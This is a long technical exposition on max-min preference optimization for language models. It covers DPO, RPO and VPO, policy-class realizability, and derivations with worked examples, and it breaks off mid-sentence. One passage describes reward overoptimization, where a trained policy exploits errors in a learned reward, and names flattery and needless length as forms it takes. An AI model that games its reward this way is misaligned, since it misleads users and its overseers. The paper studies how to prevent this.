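# Policy-class realizability assumptions in max-min preference optimization

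## Rewards, policies and the max-min objective

Max-min preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on human comparisons of their answers. Many different scoring rules, or reward functions, can fit the same comparisons, and these methods choose the model that does best under the least favourable reward function that fits. Searching over reward functions takes a lot of computation when each one is a large neural network, so practical versions replace the reward function with an expression in terms of the language model's own probabilities. This replacement relies on an assumption about which probability distributions the model can represent, called policy-class realizability.

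The theory treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Training on preferences starts from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Each preference example is a triple of a prompt, the response a labeler chose and the one they rejected.

### Comparisons and rewards

To learn from such triples, a method needs an account of how labelers choose. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

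$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so labelers pick the better response about 73% of the time. With no gap they split evenly, and with a gap of 3 they pick the better response about 95% of the time.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so responses with rewards 1 and 0 produce the same choice probabilities as responses with rewards 101 and 100. Labelers also never compare answers to different prompts, so the unknown constant added to the rewards can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities and lead to the same trained policy. The ambiguity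 is therefore harmless in ordinary training. It matters when a method has to evaluate a policy's total reward, because, as *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei et al., 2024) points out, shifting the reward changes that total by the average shift.

### Two-stage training

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons in two stages. The first fits an *explicit reward*, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, with one extra layer on top. They choose its parameters by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the preference loss

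$$\mathcal L_D(r) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one and N the number of comparisons.

In the second stage the reward stays fixed and the policy changes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

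KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare under π_ref. The coefficient β > 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

If the maximization runs over all policies, its solution has a closed form, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, restate in their tutorial on the field:

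$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

This π_r is the *KL-optimal policy* for r. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by Z_r(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that, for a single prompt, the penalized value of any policy q equals β log Z_r(x) − β·KL(q‖π_r). The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is positive unless q = π_r, so no other policy does as well.

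One can also solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a shift that comparisons cannot detect. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities, is the policy's *implicit reward*. Anyone who has a policy and its reference can compute it without a reward model.

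The table below applies both formulas to a case with one prompt and three responses. The rewards and reference probabilities come from an example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), and the last two columns follow from the formulas with β = 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | KL-optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
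| a | 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.73 |

Here Z is about 2.07 and log Z is about 0.725, so each implicit reward is about 0.725 lower than the corresponding reward. The differences between rewards don't change. The implicit reward of a is still 0.5 above that of b, which corresponds to a 62% preference for a. The penalized value of the KL-optimal policy is also about 0.725. A policy that always answered a would get a reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.45) ≈ 0.80, so its penalized value is only 0.20. Halving β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for diverging from the reference, and the optimal probabilities become 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02.

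### When the fitted reward is wrong

Suppose labelers have compared a with b thousands of times but have never seen c. The comparisons fix the gap between a and b close to 0.5, but no term of the preference loss contains r(c), so a reward of 3 for c fits the data as well as the true reward of 0. A neural reward model still assigns c a number by generalizing from the text it did train on. If that number is 3, the second stage raises the probability of c from 10% to 51%, and the true expected reward drops from 0.675 under the reference policy to about 0.40, even though the expected fitted reward rises sharply.

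Underestimates do less damage. If the fitted reward had scored c too low, the second stage would have made a poor response even rarer. Maximization favours responses whose rewards are overestimated, so a reward model with modest average error can still produce a bad policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the combination of limited data and a policy that moves towards responses unlike those in the data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and needless length among the forms it takes in language models. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not remove the error. In the example, c still became the most probable response even with the penalty.

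### Pessimism

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning from fixed data is *pessimism*, which means judging a policy by a low estimate of its value wherever the data leave the reward uncertain. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains it with slot machines. Suppose one machine has paid 0.8 on average over thousands of plays and another 0.9 over three plays. Choosing by the average favours the second machine, whose record may be luck. A pessimist computes for each machine a lower confidence bound R⁻, a figure that the true mean R very probably exceeds, and picks the machine â with the highest bound. If a* is the truly best machine, the loss from this choice satisfies

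$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*),$$

because R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*). The loss depends only on how uncertain the best machine is, however little anyone knows about the others. For policies, the corresponding property is *single-policy concentrability*: a guarantee whose data requirement depends on how well the data cover the one policy used for comparison.

Pessimism can be brought into preference learning in several ways. One is to train an ensemble of reward models and score each response by the lowest of their rewards, or by their mean minus a multiple of their variance. Hahami and colleagues derive both rules as special cases of a single formula for a lowered reward. However, an ensemble requires several reward models, and its usefulness depends on how well their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the reward. Cen and colleagues describe another method, which keeps every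 reward function whose preference loss lies within some margin δ of the best fit and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. Such confidence sets are very hard to construct for large networks. Replacing the hard margin with a penalty avoids constructing the set and gives the max-min objective.

### The max-min objective

In words: for each policy, find the reward that makes the policy look worst without fitting the comparisons too badly, and then choose the policy for which this worst case is best. As Liu and colleagues write it, up to notation,

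$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y^0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\big] + \mathcal L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Here 𝓡 is the *reward class*, the set of candidate reward functions, and Π is the *policy class*. In the theory, Π contains every policy whose responses the reference policy could also produce, with no limit on network size.

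The preference loss carries a plus sign because the inner step is a minimization, so a reward that contradicts the comparisons raises the total and is less likely to be chosen as the worst case. The weight η controls how poorly a reward can fit the comparisons and still be chosen. When η is small, only rewards close to the best fit matter, and the method approaches ordinary two-stage training. When η is large, the inner step can choose a reward that fits poorly if the policy scores low enough under it. Liu and colleagues shrink η in proportion to 1/√N, so the comparisons carry more weight as their number N grows.

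The coefficient β has the same role as before. The KL term does not contain r, so it does not affect which reward is least favourable to a given policy. It does guarantee that each reward has a single best policy, and it gives that policy the closed form that the practical version of the method depends on. Liu and colleagues measure success by the true expected reward, without the KL penalty.

The objective subtracts the expected reward of a fixed baseline policy, π_base, which cancels any shift applied equally to all rewards for a prompt. Without this subtraction, if the reward class allowed arbitrary shifts, the inner minimization could lower every reward for a prompt by the same huge amount without worsening the fit, and all policies would look equally bad. Cen and colleagues obtain the same effect by allowing only rewards whose average under a fixed distribution is zero.

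The choice of baseline also affects the max-min policy, as the example with three responses shows. Let the reward class contain just two functions, one with r(c) = 0 and one with r(c) = 3, both with the correct values for a and b. They fit the comparisons equally well, so η does not affect the result. Suppose first that the baseline consists of responses that labelers chose, which here are always a or b. The worst case for any policy that puts weight on c is then r(c) = 0, and the max-min policy is the one in the table, with 5% on c. The pessimistic method therefore finds the right policy even though the data do not include c.

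If the baseline is instead the reference policy, a policy that gives c less than 10% does worst when c is worth 3, because it forgoes reward that the baseline collects, while one that gives c more than 10% does worst when c is worth 0. The policy with the best worst case therefore keeps c at 10%, with a at 56% and b at 34%. Pessimism protects against doing worse than the baseline, and it keeps the policy at the baseline where the data give no information. Liu and colleagues require at least that the data cover the baseline, and in their experiments they use the distribution of chosen responses as the baseline.

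### The policy in place of the reward

Taken literally, the max-min objective calls for a search through reward functions for every policy under consideration, and both are neural networks with billions of parameters. The way around this came from a method that its inventors designed for a different purpose. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues wanted to spare developers the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. They took the reward as the closed form expresses it and inserted it into the Bradley-Terry model. The term β log Z cancels, since it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

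$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

This is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It uses the preference loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward replacing the explicit one, and ordinary supervised training can minimize it. In summarizing forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement learning method at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by later standards, but the method spread quickly and many variants followed.

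DPO is not itself pessimistic about the reward, but its substitution can be used in any objective that involves a reward. The max-min methods use it to turn their search over rewards into a single loss on the policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also relies on it, building a worst-case reward by taking the minimum over the implicit rewards of several trained policies after shifting each reward to a common zero.

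To support the substitution, Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any given reward matches the implicit reward of some policy up to a shift. The theorem does not restrict that policy to a particular class. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that the derivation of DPO treats the policy class as tabular, with a free entry for the probability of each response to each prompt. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so it may be unable to represent the matching policy.

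Some analyses make this an explicit condition. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) assumes *realizability for the true reward* in its treatment of DPO, meaning that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the reward that generated the preferences. A max-min method compares policies under every reward in its class, and the least favourable one need not be the true one. A natural condition is therefore *realizability for every reward*, which requires the policy class to contain the KL-optimal policy for each candidate reward. For policies to stand in for rewards, the correspondence must also hold in reverse. Every policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is KL-optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward and all its shifts may lie outside the reward class.

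## From the max-min objective to a loss on the policy

Liu and colleagues turn the max-min objective into a loss on the policy in four steps. They swap the maximum and the minimum, solve the maximization over policies, rewrite each reward in terms of its KL-optimal policy, and replace that policy with a trainable language model. Theorems and algebra support the first three steps, but the last is exact only if the model can represent the right set of policies.

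Let φ(π, r) be the quantity in braces in the max-min objective. The max-min policy maximizes min_r φ(π, r) over π.

### The derivation

In the max-min order, the least favourable reward depends on the policy, and no formula gives it. In the opposite order, the closed form gives the best policy for each reward, and one then picks the reward whose best policy has the lowest value of φ. The two orders can give different values, but Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem makes them equal if φ is concave in the policy, "convex-like" in the reward, and continuous over a compact reward class (for a class with finitely many parameters, one that is closed and bounded). Concavity in the policy needs no further assumption, because the expected reward is linear in π, the KL penalty is convex, and the class of all policies supported where the reference is contains every mixture of its members. Convex-like means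 that for any two rewards r₁ and r₂ and any weight α between 0 and 1, the class contains a single r₃ with φ(π, r₃) ≤ αφ(π, r₁) + (1−α)φ(π, r₂) for every policy. A convex reward class, such as the linear reward models that Liu and colleagues mention, has this property because the weighted average of r₁ and r₂ can serve as r₃. A class of neural reward models of fixed size may not have it, because a network of that size may be unable to compute the average of two others.

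Equal values do not yet give equal policies. Let π̂ be the max-min policy and r̂ the reward that solves the reversed problem. Then

$$\min_{r}\phi(\hat\pi,r)\;\le\;\phi(\hat\pi,\hat r)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}\phi(\pi,\hat r).$$

The left end is the max-min value and the right end is the min-max value. When they are equal, π̂ must be a best policy for r̂. The KL penalty makes that best policy unique, so π̂ is the KL-optimal policy for r̂. This is the equivalence theorem, which the rest of the derivation relies on. Without the KL term, the last step would fail because several policies could tie for best.

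The maximization over policies is now easy. For a fixed reward, the best policy is π_r and its penalized value is the average of β log Z_r(x), so the reversed problem becomes

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y^0)\big]+\mathcal L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Next comes the substitution. Since r equals β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r, the bracket reduces to −β log(π_r(y⁰|x)/π_ref(y⁰|x)), and the preference loss becomes the DPO loss. After dropping a constant that involves only the reference policy, one gets

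$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[-\log\pi_r(y^0\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi_r)\Big\}.$$

The normalizer Z_r cancels in both terms because each contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting the baseline's reward therefore also removes Z_r's intractable sum over all possible responses.

So far the problem is still a search over rewards, although every reward enters only through its KL-optimal policy. Liu and colleagues take this as the reason to search over policies instead, and replace π_r by a model π_θ with weights θ:

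$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^0\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi_\theta)\Big\}.$$

This loss is *DPO plus log-likelihood*, called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). With the chosen responses as the baseline, it takes no more computation than DPO, which already needs the log-probability of each chosen response. The DPO gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, and β changes only the size of the gradient on each pair. The added term changes the gradient's direction because it raises the log-probability of the baseline responses regardless of what happens to the rejected ones. RPO did better than DPO on several benchmarks, but we cannot tell from benchmark scores whether the trained model solves the max-min problem.

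The example with three responses can be used to check these steps. Suppose the comparisons fix the rewards of a and b at 1 and 0.5, r(c) can take any value from 0 to 3, and β = 1 with the reference policy as the baseline. The max-min policy gives a 56%, b 34% and c 10%, as before. When the max and min are swapped, the reward whose best policy gains least over the baseline has r(c) ≈ 0.78, and its KL-optimal policy is again 56%, 34% and 10%. The loss on the policy also gives c 10%, when we hold the ratio of a to b at the value the comparisons fix and maximize the expected log-probability of responses drawn from the reference policy.

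If the reward class contains only the two end values, r(c) = 0 and r(c) = 3, the max-min policy stays the same. The reversed problem, however, now selects r(c) = 0, whose KL-optimal policy gives c a probability of only 5%. The class lacks the intermediate reward that would make both problems give the same policy.

### What the theorems cover

The statistical guarantee of Liu and colleagues concerns the max-min policy itself. Suppose that the true reward r* belongs to the reward class and that all rewards in the class lie between 0 and R. Write V(π) for a policy's true expected reward. For any comparison policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

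$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})]}{4\sqrt N}.$$

The quantity ι is the square root of log(𝒩/δ), where 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class closely. C is a coverage coefficient. With Δ_r = r(x, y) − r(x, y⁰) for the gap between two rewards, it is

$$C=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}[\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\rm data}\,|\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r|^2}}\right\}.$$

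The numerator is the error in a candidate's reward gaps on responses from the comparison policy and the baseline. The denominator is the typical error on the pairs that labelers compared. If C is moderate, a reward that is nearly right on the data cannot be badly wrong about π. C does not depend on any other policy's coverage, so this is a case of single-policy concentrability.

The bound is numerically weak. The factor (1 + e^R)² is about 14 for R = 1 and 445 for R = 3. With R = 3 and 60,000 comparisons, the first term is at least 1.1 even for the most favourable C and ι, while the largest possible gap is only 3. A large neural reward class would make ι much bigger. The result is more useful for its 1/√N rate, which holds even when the data cover other policies poorly.

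The proof follows the slot-machine argument. The policy π̂ has the best worst case, so its worst case is at least as good as that of π. The true reward is in the class, so the true value of π̂ is below its worst case by at most a small term for the fit to the data. The loss against π is therefore at most that term plus the amount by which the worst case underestimates π, and coverage limits this underestimate.

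Neither inequality needs the policy class to contain all policies. If a developer kept an explicit reward and solved the max-min problem exactly over a small policy class, the same proof would bound the loss against every policy in that class, even if the class did not contain the KL-optimal policy for any reward. Pessimism alone therefore does not require policy-class realizability, which becomes necessary only when policies replace rewards.

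A corollary combines the guarantee with the equivalence theorem to show that, if the reward class is compact and convex-like, the KL-optimal policy of r̂ satisfies the same bound. In all these results, the policy class is the set of all policies whose support lies within that of the reference policy, π_ref. Multiplying π_ref by a positive exponential cannot give probability to a response that π_ref excludes, so every KL-optimal policy is in this class and the theorems do not need a realizability assumption on policies.

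The practical algorithm minimizes the final loss over network weights, a step the proofs don't cover. The corollary concerns a reward r̂ found by minimizing over 𝓡, and neither its statement nor its proof involves the weight space Θ. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present it as the guarantee for the algorithm. It does apply to the algorithm if the weights that minimize the loss represent the KL-optimal policy of r̂, and if training finds them. Their extension to new prompts multiplies the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's probability at test time to its probability in training. It also concerns the KL-optimal policy of r̂, so it applies to the algorithm under the same conditions.

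### The same replacement in VPO

Cen, Mei and colleagues independently derived almost the same loss, which they call value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). They begin with the reward r, which their offline method chooses to minimize the preference loss plus α times J*(r), the highest penalized value that any policy attains under r. The added term penalizes rewards that make the highest attainable value too large. Their rewards must average zero over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses from a calibration policy, π_cal.

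Under the KL-optimal policy, the quantity r − β log(π_r/π_ref) equals β log Z_r for every response to a given prompt. One may therefore average it over responses from any policy. Averaging over π_cal, where the mean reward is zero, gives

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Adding this to the DPO loss again gives DPO plus log-likelihood, with π_cal as the baseline. VPO sums the preference loss over comparisons, whereas RPO averages it, so α corresponds to ηN. Cen, Mei and colleagues also show that the resulting reward and policy form a saddle point, meaning each is the best response to the other, and hence that the policy solves a max-min problem.

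At this point the minimization still runs over the KL-optimal policies of normalized rewards. The paper then removes this restriction and minimizes over policies, because every policy is optimal for some normalized reward. That reward is the policy's implicit reward minus its average under π_cal. The construction works whenever the policy gives positive probability to everything the reference can produce and the average is finite. The normalized class contains every function with mean zero, so it includes every reward constructed this way. The restriction can therefore be dropped when the minimization is over all such policies.

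The performance guarantee, however, uses a much smaller reward class. It assumes that the true reward is linear, r*(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), where φ lists d fixed features of a prompt and response, and that the candidate rewards have the same form. A policy chosen freely is generally not optimal for any such reward, so the argument for dropping the constraint no longer applies. Cen, Mei and colleagues take the fitted reward in their proof to be the minimizer over linear normalized rewards. The theorem therefore covers a search over the matching policies, whose log-ratios to the reference are linear in the features, but not a free search over policies or network weights.

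The theorem also requires the weight vectors of the true and fitted rewards to have length at most some B, and its constants grow like e^B. This is an ordinary assumption about the problem for the true reward, but for the fitted reward it is a condition on the algorithm's output, because the minimization analysed in the proof imposes only the normalization and does not limit the vector's length.

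Two terms in this bound depend on coverage. The first measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy, as single-policy concentrability does. The second, κ, depends on the features of the learned policy, which are unknown before training. In general, κ is at most 4/(λ + 1/N), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that records how the features differ within compared pairs. If the features never differ within pairs along some direction, λ is zero and this limit rises to 4N. A useful bound before training therefore requires either data that cover every direction or a separate argument about the learned policy's features.

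Averaged over 50 runs, offline VPO came closer to the optimum than a maximum-likelihood baseline in two synthetic tests. One test had ten responses and a free parameter for each. The other had 50 responses per prompt, a reward linear in ten features and policies built from the same ten features. In both, the policy class contained the policies that the derivation requires, so the tests did not cover the case where some are missing. Cen, Mei and colleagues also trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they do not establish that the policy class contains the required policies there. Chi and colleagues repeat the derivation in their 2025 tutorial, drop the constraint for the same reason and cite the guarantee for linear rewards.

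### The two inclusions

Both derivations end with a minimization over the KL-optimal policies of the reward class, the set Π_𝓡 = {π_r : r ∈ 𝓡}. Training minimizes the same loss over the policies that the network can represent, the set Π_Θ. The replacement is exact for every dataset when the two sets are equal, which takes two inclusions:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal R}\subseteq\Pi_\Theta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pi_\Theta\subseteq\Pi_{\mathcal R}.$$

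The inclusion on the left is realizability for every reward. The reverse inclusion, on the right, requires every policy's implicit reward to belong to the reward class after a suitable shift for each prompt.

If the network cannot represent a reward's KL-optimal policy, it may also be unable to represent the solution of the max-min problem, and training then produces some other policy. If the reverse inclusion fails, the network can represent policies that correspond to no admissible reward. One of them may achieve a lower loss than any policy in Π_𝓡, and training will then favor it.

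The three responses illustrate the second kind of failure. Suppose r(c) again ranges from 0 to 3, but the baseline is now the chosen responses, which are always a or b. The least favourable admissible reward has r(c) = 0, and its KL-optimal policy gives c 5%. An unconstrained minimization over policies can always raise the log-probability of the chosen responses by taking more probability from c, so it approaches 62% for a, 38% for b and 0% for c. The implicit reward of c then falls without limit, although the reward class never allowed it below 0. This does no harm here because c is a poor response, but the loss would also push the probability of an excellent response toward zero if labelers had never seen it.

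One option is to define the reward class as the set of implicit rewards the network can express. Both inclusions then hold by definition, so realizability for every reward is trivial, but the theorems' other conditions now apply to the network. Its implicit rewards must include the true reward up to a shift, stay within a known range, and form a compact, convex-like class. Averaging two implicit rewards with weights α and 1 − α corresponds to the policy proportional to π₁^α π₂^(1−α), a geometric mixture of the two policies. The simplest way to satisfy the convex-like condition is for the network to represent every such mixture, but a fixed architecture does not generally guarantee that it can.

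### One reward or every reward

For DPO, realizability for the true reward r* is a reasonable assumption. DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, and the standard analysis compares how well the learned policy and the KL-optimal policy for r* fit the data. If the policy class contains the KL-optimal policy, the learned policy fits the data at least as well. With enough comparisons of the relevant responses, the learned policy's implicit reward gaps must then be close to the true ones. The class does not also need to contain the optimal policies for other rewards.

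A max-min method selects a reward other than the best-fitting one. Which reward it selects depends on the comparisons, η, β and the baseline. In the example with three responses, the true value of r(c) is 0, but the least favourable value is 0.78 when the reference policy is the baseline. If a policy class contains the policy with 5% on c but not the one with 10%, it satisfies realizability for the true reward yet cannot represent the max-min solution. For a particular dataset, the class would only need to contain the KL-optimal policy for the least favourable reward. That reward is not known in advance, so a general guarantee has to assume that the class contains the KL-optimal policy for every candidate reward.

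The weaker assumption still gives an upper bound. If the class contains the KL-optimal policy of r*, the trained policy's total loss is no higher than that policy's. It follows algebraically that the trained policy's penalized value under its own implicit reward, relative to the baseline, is not much higher than the best penalized value attainable under the true reward. But a pessimistic guarantee also requires the trained policy to do at least as well under the true reward as under its implicit reward, and that follows only if the implicit reward is the least favourable one *for that policy*. Exchanging the maximum and minimum ensured this property, which may fail when the search covers the wrong set.

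### A case in which both inclusions hold

Linear rewards show what a complete match looks like. Let the reward class contain the functions r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let the policy class contain the log-linear policies

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},\qquad \|\theta\|\le B'.$$

The KL-optimal policy for the reward w·φ is proportional to the reference policy times exp(w·φ/β), so it is the log-linear policy with θ = w/β. Conversely, the implicit reward of π_θ is βθ·φ up to a shift. The policy class therefore contains the optimal policy for every admissible reward if B′ ≥ B/β, and each policy in the class is optimal for some admissible reward if B′ ≤ B/β. Both conditions hold when B′ = B/β.

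Suppose B = 1 and β = 0.1. The policy class must then include weights of length up to 10. If it stops at 5, it contains no matching policy for rewards with ‖w‖ above 0.5, unless some features are redundant. If it extends to 20, it includes policies whose implicit rewards are twice as large as the reward class permits.

The maximum and minimum can also be exchanged here, because a ball of weight vectors is convex and compact. The derivation maximizes over all policies and its solution is log-linear, so it does not matter that choosing at random between two log-linear policies generally gives a policy outside that class.

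The following table sets this case beside the others. It leaves aside policies that give zero probability to something the reference can produce.

| Reward class | Policies searched | Does every reward have its KL-optimal policy? | Does every policy have an admissible reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards between 0 and R | All policies | Yes | No |
| All rewards with mean zero under π_cal | All policies | Yes | Yes, if the mean is finite |
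| Linear rewards, length up to B | All policies | Yes | No |
| Linear rewards, length up to B | Log-linear, length up to B/β | Yes | Yes |
| A reward class fixed in advance | A neural network | Not established | Not established |

Language models are log-linear only in their last layer, which computes each token's score as a linear function of internal features. Training changes those features as well as the final weights, so the policy class does not have the fixed φ that the argument requires.

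### A demand that grows with the data

For rewards between 0 and R, the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt can differ by as much as R/β under a KL-optimal policy. To obtain their guarantee, Liu and colleagues set β = 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, which raises this limit to R√N. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore doubles the range of log-ratios that the policy class must span, even though the reward class stays the same. In the log-linear case, the policy class must allow θ to have a length of up to B√N. If the reward class has B = 1 and the policy class has B′ = 50, then beyond 2,500 comparisons the policy class no longer contains the KL-optimal policies for some rewards.

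UltraFeedback, one of the paper's training sets, has about 60,000 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, the theorem's β is about 0.004 and the range is about 245R, a figure calculated from the paper's formula but not stated in the paper. For R = 1, the policy would have to be able to shift the odds between two responses by a factor of e²⁴⁵, or roughly 10¹⁰⁶.

A log-ratio of 245 is less extreme for long texts, because spreading it evenly over 500 tokens changes each token's probability by a factor of only about 1.6. But two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ only in their last digit. If the reward class contains a reward that gives one solution R and the other 0, the probabilities of that digit must account for the entire difference.

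Keeping β fixed avoids the growing range but weakens the theorem. The bound contains a term β·KL(π‖π_ref), which vanishes with more data only if β does. With β = 0.1 and a comparison policy at a divergence of 10 from the reference, this term allows a loss of 1 in expected reward, however many preference comparisons there are. VPO's guarantee does not need β to shrink because Cen, Mei and colleagues measure success by the penalized value, which already includes a penalty for divergence from the reference. Liu and colleagues did not follow the theorem's schedule in their experiments. They took β from a public training recipe, used the same value for DPO and RPO, and chose η = 0.005 by comparing results on held-out data.

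## How small or non-convex policy classes lose pessimism

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO with a limited policy class fits the closest implicit reward the class can express, as measured on the pairs that labelers compared. A max-min method inherits this error, and its guarantee can also fail. Once the method replaces explicit rewards with implicit ones, its candidate rewards are the implicit rewards of the policies it can train. This set may not contain the true reward. Even if it does, it may be non-convex, meaning that it lacks some averages of its members, and then the method can no longer swap the maximum and minimum.

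### Where the guarantee uses the true reward

Pessimism works because a minimum over many rewards cannot exceed the value under any one of them. Let φ(π, r) again be the quantity inside the max-min objective and V(π) the true expected reward. If the true reward r* is a candidate, every policy π satisfies

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\phi(\pi,r)\;\le\;\phi(\pi,r^*)=\eta\big[V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\rm base})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\big]+\mathcal L_D(r^*).$$

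Rearranging gives a floor under the policy's true gain over the baseline:

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\rm base})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\;\ge\;\frac1\eta\Big[\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\phi(\pi,r)-\mathcal L_D(r^*)\Big].$$

L_D(r*) is unknown, but it is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest minimum also has the highest lower bound. The bound holds for all policies at once, including one selected because its estimate is high. An ordinary estimate has no such guarantee, since selection favours policies whose value it overestimates.

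Cen, Mei and colleagues show that the penalized minimum equals a minimum over a confidence set whose margin depends on the policy and on the weight of the value term. A hand-built confidence set has to be wide enough to include r*, whereas the penalized form only requires r* to belong to the reward class, because L_D(r*) already accounts for how badly r* fits the sample.

When the network's implicit rewards replace the reward class, the inequality still holds if r* is among them, up to a shift for each prompt. If r* is not among them, all the rewards in the minimum may overvalue a poor policy, so the minimum has no guaranteed relation to V(π).

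Gopalan and colleagues give an example of this. A best, a middle and a worst response have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy class has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so with β = 1 the implicit rewards are −θ, θ and 0, up to a shift. Nearly all comparisons are between the middle response and the worst. DPO matches their true reward gap of 1 by setting θ = 1, which lowers the expected reward from the reference policy's 1 to 0.85.

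Relative to the reference policy, the trained policy appears to gain 0.58 in expected reward under the implicit reward with θ = 1, or 0.31 after the KL penalty. Its true gain is −0.15, or −0.42 after the penalty. To detect this loss, a pessimistic method would need a candidate that shows it. Within the family, only negative values of θ rank the best response above the middle one, but they also rank the worst response above the middle one, which thousands of comparisons contradict. The data therefore rule out every candidate that would have shown the loss.

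### What the best policy in a limited class is worth

The derivation also used the closed form β log Z_r for the highest penalized value that any policy attains under a reward. A policy π other than π_r falls short of it by β·KL(π‖π_r), so for a single prompt the best value over a limited class Π is

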